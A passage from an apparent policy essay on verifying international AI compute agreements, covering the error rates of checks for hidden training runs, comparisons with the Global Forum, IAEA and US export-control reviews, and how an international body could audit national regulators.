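Only about 15% of the alarms would be genuine. If the regulator then applied a second, equally accurate and independent check to the flagged sites, about three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be genuine. But the chance of catching a particular hidden run would fall from 90% to 81%, because both checks would have to flag it.

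These error rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown for nearly all the methods. The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A meter reading and a usage log that both come from the operator, for example, may be wrong for the same reason. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which a team plays a government trying to hide a run, which could help measure how often the checks fail. Researchers tested shell-company rules in a similar way by posing as customers, and found that the rules worked much less well in practice than on paper.

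### Reviewing the reviewers

A compute exchange would also need someone to check the national regulators. Existing bodies offer different models:

| | Who checks | What they can examine | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Forum | Officials from other member countries | Laws, procedures, statistics and interviews | A published rating, closer follow-up, possible blacklisting |
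| IAEA | The agency's own inspectors | Nuclear material, sites, camera footage, samples and satellite images | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Its own officers | Export records, and exported goods where the host country allows it | Fines, prosecution or loss of future exports |

The Global Forum's access is the easiest for governments to accept, but its assessors mainly examine how a national authority supervises banks and do not audit the banks themselves. The Forum's direct penalties are also mild. Under the separate standard for exchange on request, a country that makes no real progress on a recommendation for more than three years must submit a timetable and report every year. According to the OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026), this applies to 17 recommendations in ten jurisdictions.

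Ratings under that older standard are high. RegFollower reports that 88% of 129 members are rated at least "Largely Compliant". The ratings alone cannot show whether this is because years of reviews have improved how countries behave or because officials are reluctant to fail a government that will later review theirs.

Being blacklisted is a real penalty for small countries, as being on the grey list for money laundering was. Julia Morse, the political scientist who studied the grey list, also co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which considers how governments could check compliance with AI agreements.

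Because there are far fewer large data centres than bank accounts, a compute body could go further than the Global Forum and check each regulator's results as well as its procedures. Its assessors could choose a few sites at random in each country and repeat the regulator's calculation, including the chip count and the unexplained hours, from the original records.

This would give the assessors access to valuable secrets. An American official checking China's reports would have good reason to look hard for errors, but also to tell the US government how many chips each Chinese company had. Permanent staff with a long ban on working for developers or intelligence agencies would be safer, though governments might still suspect them. The assessors could also work inside the host country's offices and take away only their conclusions, but other members would have to trust those conclusions without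 seeing the evidence.

The penalty could give the regulator something to lose. If assessors found a large undeclared run at a site whose account Norway had approved, Norway might have to pay for outside auditors at all its large sites for the next two years. Its data centres would face delays and extra costs, which would give them a reason to demand better supervision. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American bureau accredit private auditors, who could do this work. The international body, not the data centre, should choose the auditor for each site.
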